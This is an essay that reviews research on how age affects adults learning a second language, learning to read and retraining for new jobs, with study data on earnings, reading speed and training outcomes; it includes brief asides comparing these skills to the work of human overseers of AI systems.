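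In *Rethinking the critical period*, Mayberry and Kluender (2017) argue that age affects first and second languages in largely different ways. They attribute first-language learning to early brain development interacting with experience, which is closer to what happened in the kittens' visual cortex. A clerk who starts English at 50 already has a first language, so evidence about people who grew up without one, such as some deaf children with no access to sign language, shows little about what the clerk can learn.

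### Accent, grammar and vocabulary

Accent is the part of a language that adults seem least able to master, but there is no clear age at which the ability to learn it ends. In *It's input that matters most, not age*, Flege points out that accents keep getting stronger with later arrival well beyond 13, an age at which some researchers expected the critical period to end. Italians who immigrated at 18 had weaker accents than those who immigrated at 26. Even Italians who arrived at six still had a foreign accent as adults, and its strength depended on how often they spoke Italian.

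How many adults reach native-like grammar depends on how strictly researchers test them. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition "Defective"?* used three tasks, and between 33% and 91% of second-language learners scored within the range of native speakers, depending on the task. By contrast, *The Bilingual Native Speaker Competence* cites studies in which close testing showed every late learner to be only near-native. Both results can be true. Native speakers vary, so a learner need only match the weakest of them to fall within their range on one task, but falling within that range on every task is much harder.

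A limit on adult learning seems least likely for vocabulary. Schepens and colleagues cite evidence that word knowledge may not decline with age at all, whereas reaction times and memory for new pairs of items start to worsen at around 20. Learning a list of foreign words relies on that kind of memory, so a 50-year-old probably needs more repetitions than a 20-year-old. But adults keep learning words in their first language throughout their working lives, including the technical terms of each new job.

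### How long working proficiency takes

The best large-scale evidence on adults who need a language for skilled work comes from the Netherlands. Schepens and colleagues analysed the scores of about 56,000 immigrants who arrived between the ages of 18 and 50 and took a state exam in Dutch. The exam is for people who plan to enter higher education or work in a higher-level occupation, and it requires level B2 on the common European scale, which describes an independent user well short of a native speaker.

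The average candidate had arrived at age 31 and lived in the country for just under four years. Average scores on first attempts were above the pass mark of 500 in all four parts, from 511 for listening to 522 for reading and writing. Candidates had to pass every part, so these averages do not give the pass rate. The sample also favours successful learners, because people chose to take the exam and 85% of them had at least eleven years of education.

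Scores declined steadily with age of arrival after about 25, most steeply for speaking. The decline was slight for German speakers, whose language closely resembles Dutch, and steeper for speakers of more distant languages such as Turkish or Arabic. Longer residence went with higher scores among people who arrived young but lower scores among those who arrived later. The researchers suggest that older arrivals tend to stop improving. Fast learners may also take the exam soon after arriving, which would leave slower learners among the long-term residents who take it.

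The US State Department's Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, publishes how long English speakers typically take to reach what it calls professional working proficiency. The table gives approximate figures for full-time classes.

| Languages | Weeks | Class hours |
|---|---|---|
| Danish, Dutch, French, Spanish | 24 to 30 | 600 to 750 |
| German, Indonesian, Swahili | 36 | 900 |
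| Hindi, Russian, Vietnamese | 44 | 1,100 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin | 88 | 2,200 |

These times are only a rough guide for immigrants learning English, but they show how much an evening class can achieve. A student who attends six hours a week for two 15-week semesters gets 180 hours of instruction a year. At that pace, the easiest languages in the table would take more than three years and the hardest about twelve.

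### What language courses do for earnings

Few people in publicly funded courses come close to those totals, so the practical question is whether a few hundred hours are worthwhile. The clearest evidence comes from a free or low-cost English programme in Framingham, Massachusetts, which had at least three applicants for every place and chose among them by lottery. Heller and Slungaard Mumma (2023), in *Immigrant Integration in the United States*, followed 4,761 people who first applied between 2008 and 2016. Their average age was 37, and 88% were beginners. Because chance decided who got a place, motivation cannot explain later differences between the 1,248 winners and the 3,513 others.

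About 80% of lottery winners enrolled, as did 24% of the others, mostly through a later lottery. Winning raised the chance of ever enrolling by about 50 percentage points. Heller and Slungaard Mumma used this difference to estimate the effect of enrolling on people who enrolled because they had won. From the second to the tenth year after the lottery, enrolling raised their recorded earnings by $2,388 a year, or 56%, with a 95% confidence interval of about $600 to $4,200 (standard error $911).

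The 56% increase is large partly because the starting point is low. People who lost the lottery had average recorded earnings of $4,147 a year, but this average counts everyone without a record as earning nothing. Only 24% of applicants ever appeared in the state's earnings data, which leave out self-employment and cash wages, but 72% of enrolled students who answered a questionnaire said they had a job when they started. The 56% is therefore not the pay rise a typical student could expect.

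Enrolling also raised the number of quarters with recorded earnings by 1.64, from an average of 3.78. This 43% increase is close to the percentage gain in earnings, so most of the earnings gain may have come from more time in recorded jobs rather than higher pay. People moving out of cash work for the first time don't seem to account for most of the gain, because applicants with recorded earnings before the lottery gained about $9,800 a year, while those without gained about $900, which is indistinguishable from zero.

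The benefit also varied with how much English people already knew. Intermediate and advanced students gained about $8,700 a year. Beginners gained an estimated $1,300, with a standard error of $927, so they may have gained nothing. Applicants with common Brazilian surnames, 44% of the sample, showed no gain, and the researchers could not establish why. The main result probably overstates the gain for a displaced worker who knows no English.

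The students may not have learned very much English. Heller and Slungaard Mumma estimate that the lottery led people to take up to 216 extra hours of classes. By a national rule of thumb, that is almost enough to move up two levels, from no English to completing basic forms and leaving a clear phone message for a child at school. But students who took the same test more than once improved by only 0.23 levels per 100 hours, which would mean about half a level over 216 hours. Either a little English raises some workers' earnings a lot, or the classes also helped in other ways, such as by providing new contacts and information about jobs. Students whose English improved more tended to have larger earnings gains, but the sample was too small to be sure of the link.

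*Language Training and Refugees' Integration* (Arendt, Bolvig and colleagues, 2020) studied a Danish reform that applied to anyone who received refugee status on or after 1 January 1999. The reform entitled them to 430 more hours of Danish classes, extended the period of study from a year and a half to three years, and paid for better teachers. The researchers compared refugees who received status just before that date with those who received it just after, since the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

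Refugees' earnings began to rise four to five years after the reform. The gain was statistically significant from the sixth year and lasted. The delay fits the time refugees spent in class. They also completed more schooling and moved into jobs that involve more communication, which supports the idea that better Danish raised their earnings. The effect on employment was less certain.

The reform also cut some refugees' welfare benefits for about a year and changed how the government distributed refugees across the country. Arendt and colleagues found no extra effect on work or earnings among those who faced the benefit cut, and no sudden change in the kinds of places where refugees settled. Refugees whose first languages were very different from Danish gained the most from the reform. Speakers of distant languages had more difficulty in the Dutch exams, but people who cannot easily pick up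 a language from those around them may also benefit most from teaching.

In a randomised trial in Boston, English for Advancement, a programme combining English classes with career coaching, also raised earnings. The trial's design cannot separate the effect of the classes from that of the coaching. The table shows these results beside those from Finland and France, using a comparison by Heller and Slungaard Mumma.

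| Programme | What participants received | Change in earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham lottery | A place in a part-time English course | +56% |
| English for Advancement, Boston | English classes and career coaching | +15% |
| Danish reform of 1999 | 430 more hours of classes | +34% |
| Finnish reform of 1997 | More language training, less job-search support | +47% |
| French programme | Classes for immigrants with low test scores | −10% or +18%, depending on the analysis |

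These percentages cover different periods and groups, so they do not show which programme worked best. France is the main exception to the pattern. Arendt and colleagues note that 100 hours of classes there made immigrants more likely to be in the labour force, meaning either working or looking for work, but had no detectable effect on employment or on their ability to speak French. The French study had few participants close to the cut-off score, so its estimates are imprecise.

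### Jobs that need near-perfect language

Adults who start late seldom acquire native-like grammar, but most of these programmes raised earnings for learners who were far below that level. This is possible because most jobs do not require native-like grammar. In Framingham, nearly half of the recorded earnings came from restaurants, cleaning and other building services, shops, nursing homes and family services. A hotel kitchen worker who learns enough English to follow instructions and report a problem may become eligible for a better job while still making mistakes in every conversation.

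People can often do even skilled work despite making language mistakes. In the Dutch exam for higher-level occupations, pronunciation counts for only about 12% of the speaking marks, and word and sentence formation for about 28%. Most of the rest depends on whether the candidate says something appropriate with an adequate vocabulary. Enrolling in the Framingham course also made people 2.9 percentage points more likely to earn between $60,000 and $70,000 in at least one year, so the benefits extended beyond the lowest-paid jobs.

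The earnings evidence is much less useful for work in which every error matters, such as interpreting in court or taking a doctor's orders by telephone. None of these trials tested people in such jobs. The grammar quiz gives some idea of how many more errors late starters make. Among immersion learners with at least thirty years' experience, each year's delay in starting after age 12 raised the odds of a wrong answer by about 6%, so a delay of eighteen years roughly tripled the odds. If someone who started at 12 got three of the 95 questions wrong, someone who started at 30 would get about eight wrong.

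Five extra mistakes in a quiz would hardly matter to a shop assistant, but a court interpreter who mistranslated at that rate could change the meaning of testimony. The quiz is also easier than either job in one respect, because people could reread the sentences, while a listener has to keep up with speech and cannot replay it.

Some demanding jobs require only part of a language. A nurse must recognise drug names and doses without error but can make mistakes when talking about the weather, and an adult can drill a few hundred critical terms. For jobs like this, a test of the exchanges the work involves would be a better basis for hiring than a general grammar score or the age at which someone started learning.

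The same difference between useful and near-perfect work matters for people who oversee AI systems. A new bookkeeper who is slow and occasionally wrong can still be useful, because a colleague can correct the accounts. An overseer is often the last person to check, so nobody corrects the errors they miss, and one who catches 92% of an AI system's errors misses more than twice as many as one who catches 97%. The language trials give good reason to expect that a few hundred hours of study can make an adult more employable, but they do not show how many hours it takes to become a near-perfect overseer.

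## Learning to read as an adult

A worker who knows fifty words of English can use them the same day, which helps explain why even short language courses raised some people's earnings. Reading takes longer to become useful. Someone who can sound out every word on a safety notice but needs two minutes to do it will probably ask a colleague instead. People who learn to read as adults often remain that slow, and researchers disagree about whether the cause is a sensitive period for reading or a lack of practice.

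### Why reading has to be fast

Beginners read by decoding, which means linking letters to sounds and blending the sounds into words. With practice they start to recognise common words at a glance, and eventually they reach automaticity, the ability to perform a skill quickly and without conscious effort. A fluent reader who glances at a shop sign reads it without meaning to. Until reading becomes automatic, decoding takes up attention the reader needs to understand the text.

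Slow decoding also overloads working memory, the small store that holds the start of a sentence until the reader reaches the end. Its contents fade within seconds unless the reader keeps repeating them. *Making Sense of the Shapes* (Aker, Berry and Sawyer, 2023), a review for the Center for Global Development, puts the slowest workable reading speed at one word every 1 to 1.5 seconds, or 40 to 60 words a minute. VoxDev's *What do we know about literacy learning in adulthood?* (2024), a summary of the same research, uses 45 words a minute as the benchmark for literacy.

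The table shows how long it takes to read a twelve-word sentence at different speeds. The slowest readers in it are educated adults who learned a new script after childhood. When the psychologist Helen Abadzi interviewed and informally tested them, most read 10 to 20 words a minute.

| Reader | Words a minute | Time for a twelve-word sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Many late learners of a script | 10 to 20 | 36 to 72 seconds |
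| Benchmark for literacy | 45 | 16 seconds |
| Literate adults reading English silently | About 240 to 260 | About 3 seconds |

At 15 words a minute, a 300-word letter from a benefits office takes 20 minutes.

The table probably exaggerates the effect of starting late, because it compares informal tests in scripts such as Arabic and Thai with silent reading of English. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) made a fairer comparison in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* by giving Brazilian and Portuguese adults one minute to read as many words as they could from a list.

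| Group | When they learned to read | Average words in a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese late learners | Adulthood | About 15 |
| Brazilian late learners | Adulthood | About 30 |
| Brazilians from the same communities as the late learners | Childhood, with 2 to 7 years of school | 69 |
| Portuguese of mixed backgrounds | Childhood | 95 |
| Brazilian college graduates | Childhood | 128 |

Among Brazilians from similar communities, people who had learned to read in childhood read a little over twice as fast as those who had learned as adults. Some of the late learners read faster than the slowest person who had gone to school. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of starting age from that of practice, because the childhood learners had been reading for decades longer.

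### The case for a perceptual limit

Abadzi worked on literacy projects for the World Bank. Around 1992, she visited adults in Bangladesh who had taken nine-month courses. Most could not read at all, and the best read letter by letter. Some foreign staff who had lived in Dhaka or Bangkok for decades, and spoke the language well, admitted that they also read it letter by letter. Dyslexia is a lasting difficulty with reading words accurately and fluently, and it normally shows up in childhood. *Neoliterate adult dyslexia and literacy policies* (Abadzi, 2019) proposes one explanation for both groups. Its hypothesis of neoliterate adult dyslexia is that everyone may become dyslexic for new alphabets at about age 19, and that the difficulty then grows with age.

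The proposed cause is visual. A letter consists of strokes, curves and sometimes dots, which the reader's visual system has to bind into one shape. Children learn which features belong together without trying, by seeing thousands of examples. Abadzi thinks adults are much worse at this, so they have to decide consciously which dot belongs to which letter. Missing one dot in Arabic can turn the word for "truce" into the word for "gift". After working out two or three words this way, the reader no longer has the earlier ones in working memory.

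Beginners of any age read using a slow brain pathway that handles letters one after another. Children gradually shift to a faster pathway that recognises whole words, and Abadzi suggests that adults get stuck on the slow one. The fault might lie in the early stages of vision, which would make it similar to the kittens' problem but milder, or in brain areas that direct attention across a page. Abadzi describes these locations as tentative.

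Most of the evidence comes from interviews and small, informal tests. Abadzi has questioned dozens of educated people since 1992 and has never met anyone who learned a script after 19 and called their reading completely effortless, though that is a demanding standard. Ten of them were Greeks who learned to read Hebrew when they moved to Israel for university at 18. Those who stayed read fluently, but they avoided reading for pleasure and still had trouble scanning a page 40 years later. Those who went home slowed to below 60 words a minute. A perceptual weakness could explain the lasting effort, but daily use had clearly taken some of them far beyond reading letter by letter.

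Abadzi's own experience is more discouraging. She learned the Arabic script at 37. At 67, after about six years of substantial reading and advanced study, she read it at 30 words a minute.

The only detailed figures by age come from a literacy class of 20 women in Afghanistan, tested towards the end of a nine-month course. Reading speed correlated strongly with age (−0.74), but the scores do not show a drop at 19. The ten learners aged 16 to 19 and the three aged 20 both averaged 64 words a minute, while the seven aged 25 to 45 averaged 27. Perceptual decline could explain the older women's slower reading, but so could weaker eyesight, more housework or less schooling in childhood. In Dutch courses that Abadzi also reviews, the correlation between age and reading scores was only 0.22 in size. Abadzi acknowledges that no data yet show how results change with the age of learning.

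The educated late learners are the most interesting part of this evidence, because poverty and a poor command of the language cannot explain why they read slowly. Lack of practice still might, since someone can live in Bangkok for decades, speak Thai all day and do all their reading in English. Abadzi notes that late learners often give up after two or three lines because reading is so tiring, which would keep them slow whatever had caused the difficulty.

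### Evidence that adults can learn

Kolinsky, Leite and colleagues (2017), in *Completely illiterate adults can learn to read in less than three months*, concluded that no major lack of plasticity prevents adults from learning to read. They taught eight women who could not read, in three two-hour lessons a week for 14 weeks. The course taught letter-sound links explicitly, from the simplest to the most irregular, and combined reading with handwriting. By the end, six of the eight women could read words they had never seen.

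*Completely Illiterate Adults Can Learn to Decode in 3 Months* (2020), eTale's summary of the experiment, reports that the women who learned to read got between 21% and 85% of new words right. One woman, the oldest at 64 and the least motivated, learned to recognise single letters but not to read. The women's pace compares well with that of children, who take three to four months to learn to decode in languages with consistent spelling and two to three years in English, according to *GraphoGame*. But Abadzi accepts that adults can learn to decode. The dispute is about fluency, and after 82 hours of lessons these women still read slowly and with effort.

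Brain scans also show that adults adapt to reading. In literate people, an area of the left cortex called the visual word form area responds strongly to writing. Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults and found nearly all the brain changes that come with literacy in people who had learned late. The word area responded much more strongly in late learners than in non-readers, but beyond that its response levelled off and did not depend on how well people read. This counts against Abadzi's argument that adult learners do not engage the area enough. Late learners did make extra use of regions that support effortful letter-by-letter reading, but so do young children. Dehaene and colleagues left open whether more practice would remove the remaining differences, so the scans cannot distinguish adults who will always read this way from those who are still progressing beyond it.

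In this experiment, Dehaene and colleagues reported that words competed with faces for space in the brain mainly among people who had learned to read in childhood. The review by Aker and colleagues cites it for the opposite claim, that this competition occurs in adult learners but not in children. A later study, described in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, found that learning to read did not damage the areas for faces, houses or tools. Competition with faces is therefore a poor explanation for slow adult reading.

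Changes in the brain are also a weak guide to whether someone has a usable skill. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, analysed 21 Hindi-speaking adults who took six months of reading lessons with a professional teacher. Activity in their visual cortex became more closely coordinated with activity in deeper visual structures, and people with larger increases tended to learn more. Yet the group's average score on a word-reading test rose only from 0.6 words to 7.1. The sample was small, and 21 of the 51 people who started the experiment were not in the final analysis.

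Adults who can already read pick up a new script quickly at first. *The VWFA Is the Home of Orthographic Learning* reports that when English speakers learned an alphabet whose letters were pictures of houses, activity changed in the same brain region they used for reading English. Abadzi gives their speed after about two weeks as 22 words a minute, slightly above that of most of the people she interviewed. She also describes an experiment by Pelli and colleagues in which learners, after 3,000 practice trials, identified single letters of a foreign alphabet as well as fluent readers did but took in only one or two letters per glance, compared with about five for fluent readers. Adults therefore learn the letters fairly quickly but take longer to learn to see them in groups.

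A few adults may get through that slow part. *Literacy predicts performance on a second-order false-belief task* tested 41 women, aged 49 on average, who had spent about six months in literacy courses in Ankara. They read nine words in a minute on average, about a tenth as many as literate women. But four of them read at least as many words as the literate women. If those four started from nothing, the loss at 19 cannot be universal, although some of them may have learned a little reading as children.

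In their review *The Science of Adult Literacy*, Thomas, Knowland and Rogers (2020) found no sign that the brain places severe or intrinsic limits on adult literacy. They think plasticity declines gradually and that adults compensate with better planning and attention. Adults can make good progress within a lesson but have more trouble retaining what they learned until the next one. Thomas and colleagues were less sure how fluent adults can become, so their review is evidence against a barrier at age 19, but it doesn't show that late learners catch up.

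### What literacy programmes achieve

Ordinary classes produce small gains in reading, and many learners soon lose them. In the programmes that Aker and colleagues reviewed, dropout ranged from 17% in Niger to 58% in India, and those who stayed attended irregularly. Randomised trials found improvements in reading and maths of 0.07 to 0.37 standard deviations, according to VoxDev. An improvement of 0.2 standard deviations would move a learner from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

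In Niger, Jenny Aker, Christopher Ksoll and Travis Lybbert randomly assigned villages to either a standard adult literacy course or the same course with lessons in using a simple mobile phone. Learners in the phone villages scored 0.18 to 0.25 standard deviations higher in writing and maths, with the larger gains in maths. The advantage was still there two years later, which the researchers attribute mainly to people practising on phones outside class. Every village had classes, so the trial could not measure the effect of the course itself. The tests did not measure automaticity, and most of the gain was in simple decoding.

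A later trial by Aker and Ksoll, also in Niger, did include villages without classes. The standard course improved decoding, but fewer than 12% of learners could complete any comprehension test, and fewer than 15% reached the target speed, which Aker and colleagues give as 1.5 words a second, or 90 words a minute. That is about twice the minimum they give elsewhere, so unless it is an error, the share who could read 45 words a minute may have been higher. In some villages, staff also phoned teachers and students to ask how classes were going. These calls nearly doubled the learning gains, mostly by motivating people.

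In India, a computer-based course raised reading speed by an average of 1.7 to 4.8 words a minute, leaving learners far below 45. Unusually, though, its benefits were larger about a year after it ended.

Adults in American trials have had similar difficulty becoming fluent readers, even with more specialised teaching. Alamprese and colleagues randomly assigned adults to a curriculum focused on decoding and spelling. It improved decoding but had no statistically significant effect on spelling, word recognition, fluency or comprehension. Sabatini and colleagues found modest gains in basic reading among adults who completed courses in phonics and guided reading. Hock and colleagues taught adults strategies for monitoring their own understanding and found no significant effect, which they blamed on too little teaching.

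The most encouraging American result came from a literacy course taught by phone to Spanish speakers in Los Angeles. Ksoll and colleagues gave them more than 400 short lessons through calls, texts and quizzes. After four months, the learners' reading had improved by as much as children's does in two years of school. Being able to fit the lessons around work may have mattered as much as the content.

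Adults who learn to read better do not necessarily earn more. In Niger, adults who had learned more were more likely to save and had more secure food supplies two years later, but the programme had no measurable effect on wages or farm income. A programme in Ghana raised household consumption by 5%, but it also taught ways of earning an income, so the increase may not have come from better reading.

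### Why the results are weak

The simplest explanation for adults' slow reading after literacy courses is that the courses are too short. Thomas and colleagues estimate that children need about 2,000 hours of practice to read effortlessly, and they do not expect adults to need much less. National programmes offer between 250 hours (Pakistan) and 450 hours (Afghanistan). At six hours a week, 2,000 hours would take more than six years. A course that ends after 450 hours would therefore leave most people reading slowly even if age made no difference.

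Hours of instruction cannot be the whole explanation, however. Abadzi reports that in Dutch classes for immigrants who could not read, a few reached basic literacy in under 300 hours, while many needed more than 1,000. About 30% could not read a single word after roughly 850 hours. These learners had to learn Dutch at the same time, so their results probably understate what people can do in a language they already speak.

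Teaching is also often poor. Some textbooks have large pictures and very little text to practise on, and 45% of the Afghan police officers in one programme still could not read anything after it. In a randomised trial in Burkina Faso, adults' reading improved with extra training in hearing the separate sounds in words and in quickly recognising written material. However, no trial has yet used better methods to bring most of its learners to fluency.

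The phone calls in Niger nearly doubled the gains without a new curriculum, which is good evidence that motivation and attendance matter. Reading after the course seems to matter too. In Burkina Faso, recent graduates of a literacy programme read 20 to 30 words a minute, while graduates of earlier programmes read 45, as fast as local fourth-graders. The earlier graduates may have improved by reading in daily life, or their courses may have been better. Either way, groups of adult learners can reach 45 words a minute.

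Perceptual decline would help explain why programmes improve maths more than reading, because arithmetic requires recognising only ten digits. But many adults who cannot read already calculate prices and change in their heads, so they also start maths with an advantage.

Measuring reading speed against hours of practice would settle the matter, if the people measured started at different ages and had the same good teaching in a language they speak well. If Abadzi is right, the curves should flatten at a low speed however long people continue, and at a lower speed for those who started later. If lack of practice is the main problem, late starters' speeds should keep rising, perhaps more slowly than children's. Plotting speed against hours attended would account for absence, and testing people again a year later would show how much they lose if they stop reading. Literacy programmes rarely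 record words per minute, so these curves do not yet exist for adults.

For now, too little practice is the best-supported explanation. Adult classes provide a fraction of the hours that children get, and several groups improved when they practised more or kept using the skill. Ageing may well raise the number of hours an adult needs, as it seems to for grammar, but the evidence for a sudden universal loss at 19 is weak.

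### Skills that are useful only once they are automatic

Unlike most skills displaced workers have to learn, reading is of little use when only partly learned. A slow bookkeeper can still be useful, but someone who reads 15 words a minute often gets no meaning from the page and so has little reason to keep reading. Once people can read 60 words a minute, they can practice on street signs and text messages. Below that speed, everyday life offers almost no practice, which may be why gains from short courses fade. In Bangladesh, Abadzi met poor women who had learned to read as children and still read effortlessly, despite having little to read from day to day.

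The time it takes to read fluently affects how to spend a training budget. Suppose that adults need 2,000 hours, as children do, and that a programme can pay for 2,000 hours in total. It could make one person fluent, or give five people 400 hours each and leave them all reading too slowly to use the skill. Real programmes have better options, because learners can do much of the practice at home without a teacher. But a programme that counts enrolments, or learners who can name the letters, will tend to divide its hours among too many people. A test of accuracy has the same weakness, because a graduate who reads every word correctly at 15 words a minute would pass it.

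The billing clerk already reads fluently, so this threshold matters mainly for displaced workers who read poorly.

Other work has a similar threshold when the worker cannot set the pace. Abadzi raises the possibility that adults may have the same difficulty becoming automatic at reading music and at air traffic control. An air traffic controller who identifies every conflict between aircraft correctly, but a minute late, has failed at the job. The software engineer who reviews an AI agent's code, by contrast, can stop and reread a difficult line as long as the code can wait. The engineer would not have that time if the job were to watch the agent work and stop it before it made a mistake.

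## How age affects learning a new job

Most displaced workers have to learn the rules, software and routines of a new job, but not a new language. On average, older trainees take longer than younger ones and do somewhat worse in tests at the end. But trainees of the same age differ from one another far more than the average 50-year-old differs from the average 30-year-old. Age also seems to matter less when the new job resembles one the trainee already knows.

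### Fluid and crystallised ability

Fluid ability is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the rule behind a sequence of shapes. Crystallised ability is accumulated knowledge, such as vocabulary or an understanding of how insurance claims usually go. According to research summarised in *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025), memory capacity, attention and processing speed, which are part of fluid ability, start to decline in early adulthood. Vocabulary and general knowledge often keep growing until about 50 and then level off.

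Most jobs use both abilities, in proportions that change with experience. A newly hired bookkeeper needs fluid ability to learn an unfamiliar accounting program, while one with twenty years' experience has seen most of the problems before and remembers how to fix them. This may explain why older employees generally perform as well as younger ones in jobs they already have. *Cumulative Evidence of the Relationship Between Employee Age and Job Performance* (McEvoy and Cascio, 1989) combined 96 studies of 38,983 people and found that age and performance were generally unrelated. Some decline could still be missing from those figures, because people who struggle in a job often leave it.

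Losing a job takes away part of this protection. The 50-year-old clerk knows how the insurer's billing system works, which claims tend to go wrong and whom to call about them, but much of that knowledge is useless to another employer. In a new trade, the clerk again has to solve unfamiliar problems all day, which is harder at 50 than it was at 25.

### Comparing people of different ages

The simplest way to study ageing is to test people of different ages in the same year, but this confuses age with generation. A 60-year-old tested today went to school thirty years before a 30-year-old did, and may have left earlier or had worse teaching. If the 60-year-old scores lower, the cause could be ageing, schooling or both. Testing the same people again years later avoids most of this problem, because their schooling does not change between tests.

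Hanushek and colleagues analysed the test scores of 3,263 adults from a large representative sample of Germans aged 16 to 65. These adults took an international test of everyday reading and maths in 2011 or 2012 and again three and a half years later. The researchers corrected for luck, because someone who had a bad day at the first test will probably do better at the second without having learned anything, and someone who guessed well will probably do worse.

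When Hanushek and colleagues compared people of different ages at one date, across 25 countries, average reading and maths scores began to fall in the late twenties or early thirties. But when they followed the same Germans over time, reading skill rose until 46 and maths skill until 41. Reading then declined slightly. Maths declined more, but even at 65 it was no lower than in the early twenties.

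The researchers calculated the average yearly change at each age and joined these changes into one curve from 16 to 65. The study did not follow anyone for that whole span, so the curve assumes that people born in 1950 changed at the same rate at 40 as people born in 1970. The researchers acknowledge that they could not test this assumption.

### Does using a skill preserve it?

The averages hide a large difference between people who use these skills often and people who don't. Hanushek and colleagues asked workers how often they did things like calculating costs or reading letters and emails, at work and at home. Among those who used a skill more than the median, average scores rose into the fifties and then levelled off, with no decline by 65, while among those who used it less, scores began to fall in the mid-thirties.

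The split held within most occupations and levels of education. After 40, office workers and graduates improved only if they used their skills frequently. Manual workers who used maths frequently had no significant loss in maths skills, but their reading still declined. Women's maths skills began to fall in their early thirties, earlier than men's, and only frequent use prevented a loss after 40.

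Practice may preserve skill, but this study cannot confirm it because the researchers did not assign people to read more or less. They measured use at the first test and the change in skill afterwards, so a later decline cannot have caused the earlier difference in use. But a decline that began before the first test could have reduced use, if people who were finding maths harder had begun to avoid it. Frequent users may also differ in other ways that protect their skills, such as having more stimulating jobs. The association between use and yearly growth in reading skill fell by about half, from 0.108 to 0.055 standard deviations, once the researchers accounted for occupation, education and sex.

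The data on alcohol are a good reason for caution about concluding that using skills preserves them. People who drank relatively heavily also kept their skills, including numeracy, better after their early forties. But they used both skills more, and the association with drinking was no longer significant when the researchers analysed it together with skill use and other habits. The association with skill use remained clearly significant in that analysis, so use is a much better candidate for a cause. An unmeasured factor could still explain that association, just as skill use and other habits could explain the one with drinking.

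If using a skill does protect it, losing a job could start a decline. Skill growth was about twice as strongly associated with use at work as with use at home, and a clerk who loses their job no longer checks bills every day. A long gap before retraining could therefore leave the clerk less prepared for it. However, the study did not follow people who lost their jobs, and it measured reading and maths, which its participants had practised since childhood. Studies of training courses are better evidence of how well older adults learn something new.

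### What training studies find

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have examined age and job-related training. Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Kubeck and colleagues (1996), in *Does Job-Related Training Performance Decline With Age?*, found that older trainees tended to master less of the material (−0.26) and take longer to complete training (0.42). Davenport, Young and colleagues (2022), in *A lifespan development perspective and meta‐analysis on the relationship between age*, found weaker correlations of −0.14 for performance and 0.19 for time, across 60 samples with 10,003 people in total.

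These numbers are easier to interpret as a contest between two trainees. Suppose that the ages of people in a course have a standard deviation of ten years, so that a 30-year-old and a 50-year-old are two standard deviations apart. If scores follow a bell curve and change steadily with age, the chance that the 50-year-old does better is

P = Φ(−√2 × |r| / √(1 − r²))

Here *r* is the correlation, |*r*| is the correlation without its sign, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. If age made no difference, the chance would be 50%.

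| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Correlation with age | Chance that the 50-year-old does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubeck and colleagues | Mastery | −0.26 | 35% |
| Davenport and colleagues | Performance | −0.14 | 42% |
| Kubeck and colleagues | Time to finish | 0.42 | 26% |
| Davenport and colleagues | Time to finish | 0.19 | 39% |

On the newer estimates, an employer who always chose the 30-year-old would pick the weaker learner about four times in ten. Age accounts for only 2% of the variation in performance on these estimates, and 7% on the older one. The rest includes the effects of aptitude, motivation, schooling and experience.

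Training time matters more for planning. If a course takes people 100 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 20 hours, a correlation of 0.19 between age and training time means that the average 50-year-old needs about 8 hours more than the average 30-year-old. With a correlation of 0.42, the difference is about 17 hours. Either is manageable for someone who can stay a few more days, but if the course has a fixed end date, slower learners can fail because they run out of time.

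Davenport and colleagues also report much worse results for older trainees in studies that compared a younger group with an older one. The older group scored 1.08 standard deviations lower and took 1.25 standard deviations longer. With that gap in scores, a randomly chosen older trainee would outscore a randomly chosen younger one only about 22% of the time.

Part of the reason is probably that such studies tend to compare people in their twenties with people in their sixties or seventies and leave out everyone in between. But a correlation of −0.14 would predict a gap of only about 0.6 standard deviations between people 45 years apart in age, so this can't be the whole explanation. Fluid ability declines faster late in life, which would widen the gap between the youngest and oldest groups. The group comparisons also involved far fewer people (1,242 for performance, against 5,642 for the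 correlation). For a 50-year-old clerk, the correlations are probably the better guide, since few people retrain at 70.

It is also unclear why the newer correlations are weaker. Older people today may be healthier, better educated and more used to computers than those in the studies Kubeck and colleagues collected, or the two meta-analyses may have covered different kinds of training. Older trainees in the newer analysis were slightly less confident after training that they could use what they had learned (a correlation of −0.08), but they liked the training as much as younger trainees did.

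### Air traffic control as a hard case

An average over many courses could hide a few jobs in which age matters a lot. Air traffic control is a likely example, because controllers have to track several aircraft at once, decide quickly and almost never make a serious mistake. It is also one of the few civilian jobs with a legal age limit for new entrants, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the failure rates on which the limit is based.

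Trites and Cobb (1962), in *Problems in Air Traffic Management*, studied two groups of air traffic control trainees who started in 1960 and 1961. En route trainees were learning to direct aircraft between airports, and terminal trainees were learning to direct them near airports.

| Age at entry | En route trainees | Share who failed | Terminal trainees | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 26 | 197 | 14% | 93 | 3% |
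| 27 to 32 | 87 | 20% | 43 | 7% |
| 33 to 38 | 29 | 34% | 14 | 21% |
| 39 to 45 | 48 | 54% | 7 | 29% |

The gap persisted after the course. Some months later, the researchers asked supervisors about graduates of the earlier classes. They counted a trainee as satisfactory only if the person had graduated, was still with the agency, was not in the bottom quarter of ratings, and had not been called unsafe or unwanted by any supervisor. About half of those who had entered before age 33 met this standard, compared with about one in five who had entered later. Supervisors knew the trainees' ages, so prejudice may have lowered some ratings. The ratings also did not worsen steadily with age, as the 27 to 32 age group had the largest share of people considered unsafe.

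Trites and Cobb recommended a maximum entry age. In their data, refusing everyone aged 33 or over would have kept out 36 of the 80 en route trainees who failed the course, but also 41 people who passed. The agency could reasonably accept that trade-off because few of the older graduates went on to satisfy their supervisors, but a 40-year-old applicant who would have been good at the job would have had reason to object.

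The agency's next large study tested whether experience removed the gap. In *The Relationship Between Chronological Age and Aptitude Test Measures*, Cobb, Lay and Bourdet (1971) followed 710 men who entered basic training between November 1968 and March 1970. Most were former military controllers with so much relevant experience that the agency had excused them from its aptitude test. Even so, 31% of those aged 35 or over failed or withdrew from the eight-week course, compared with 10.8% of the younger men.

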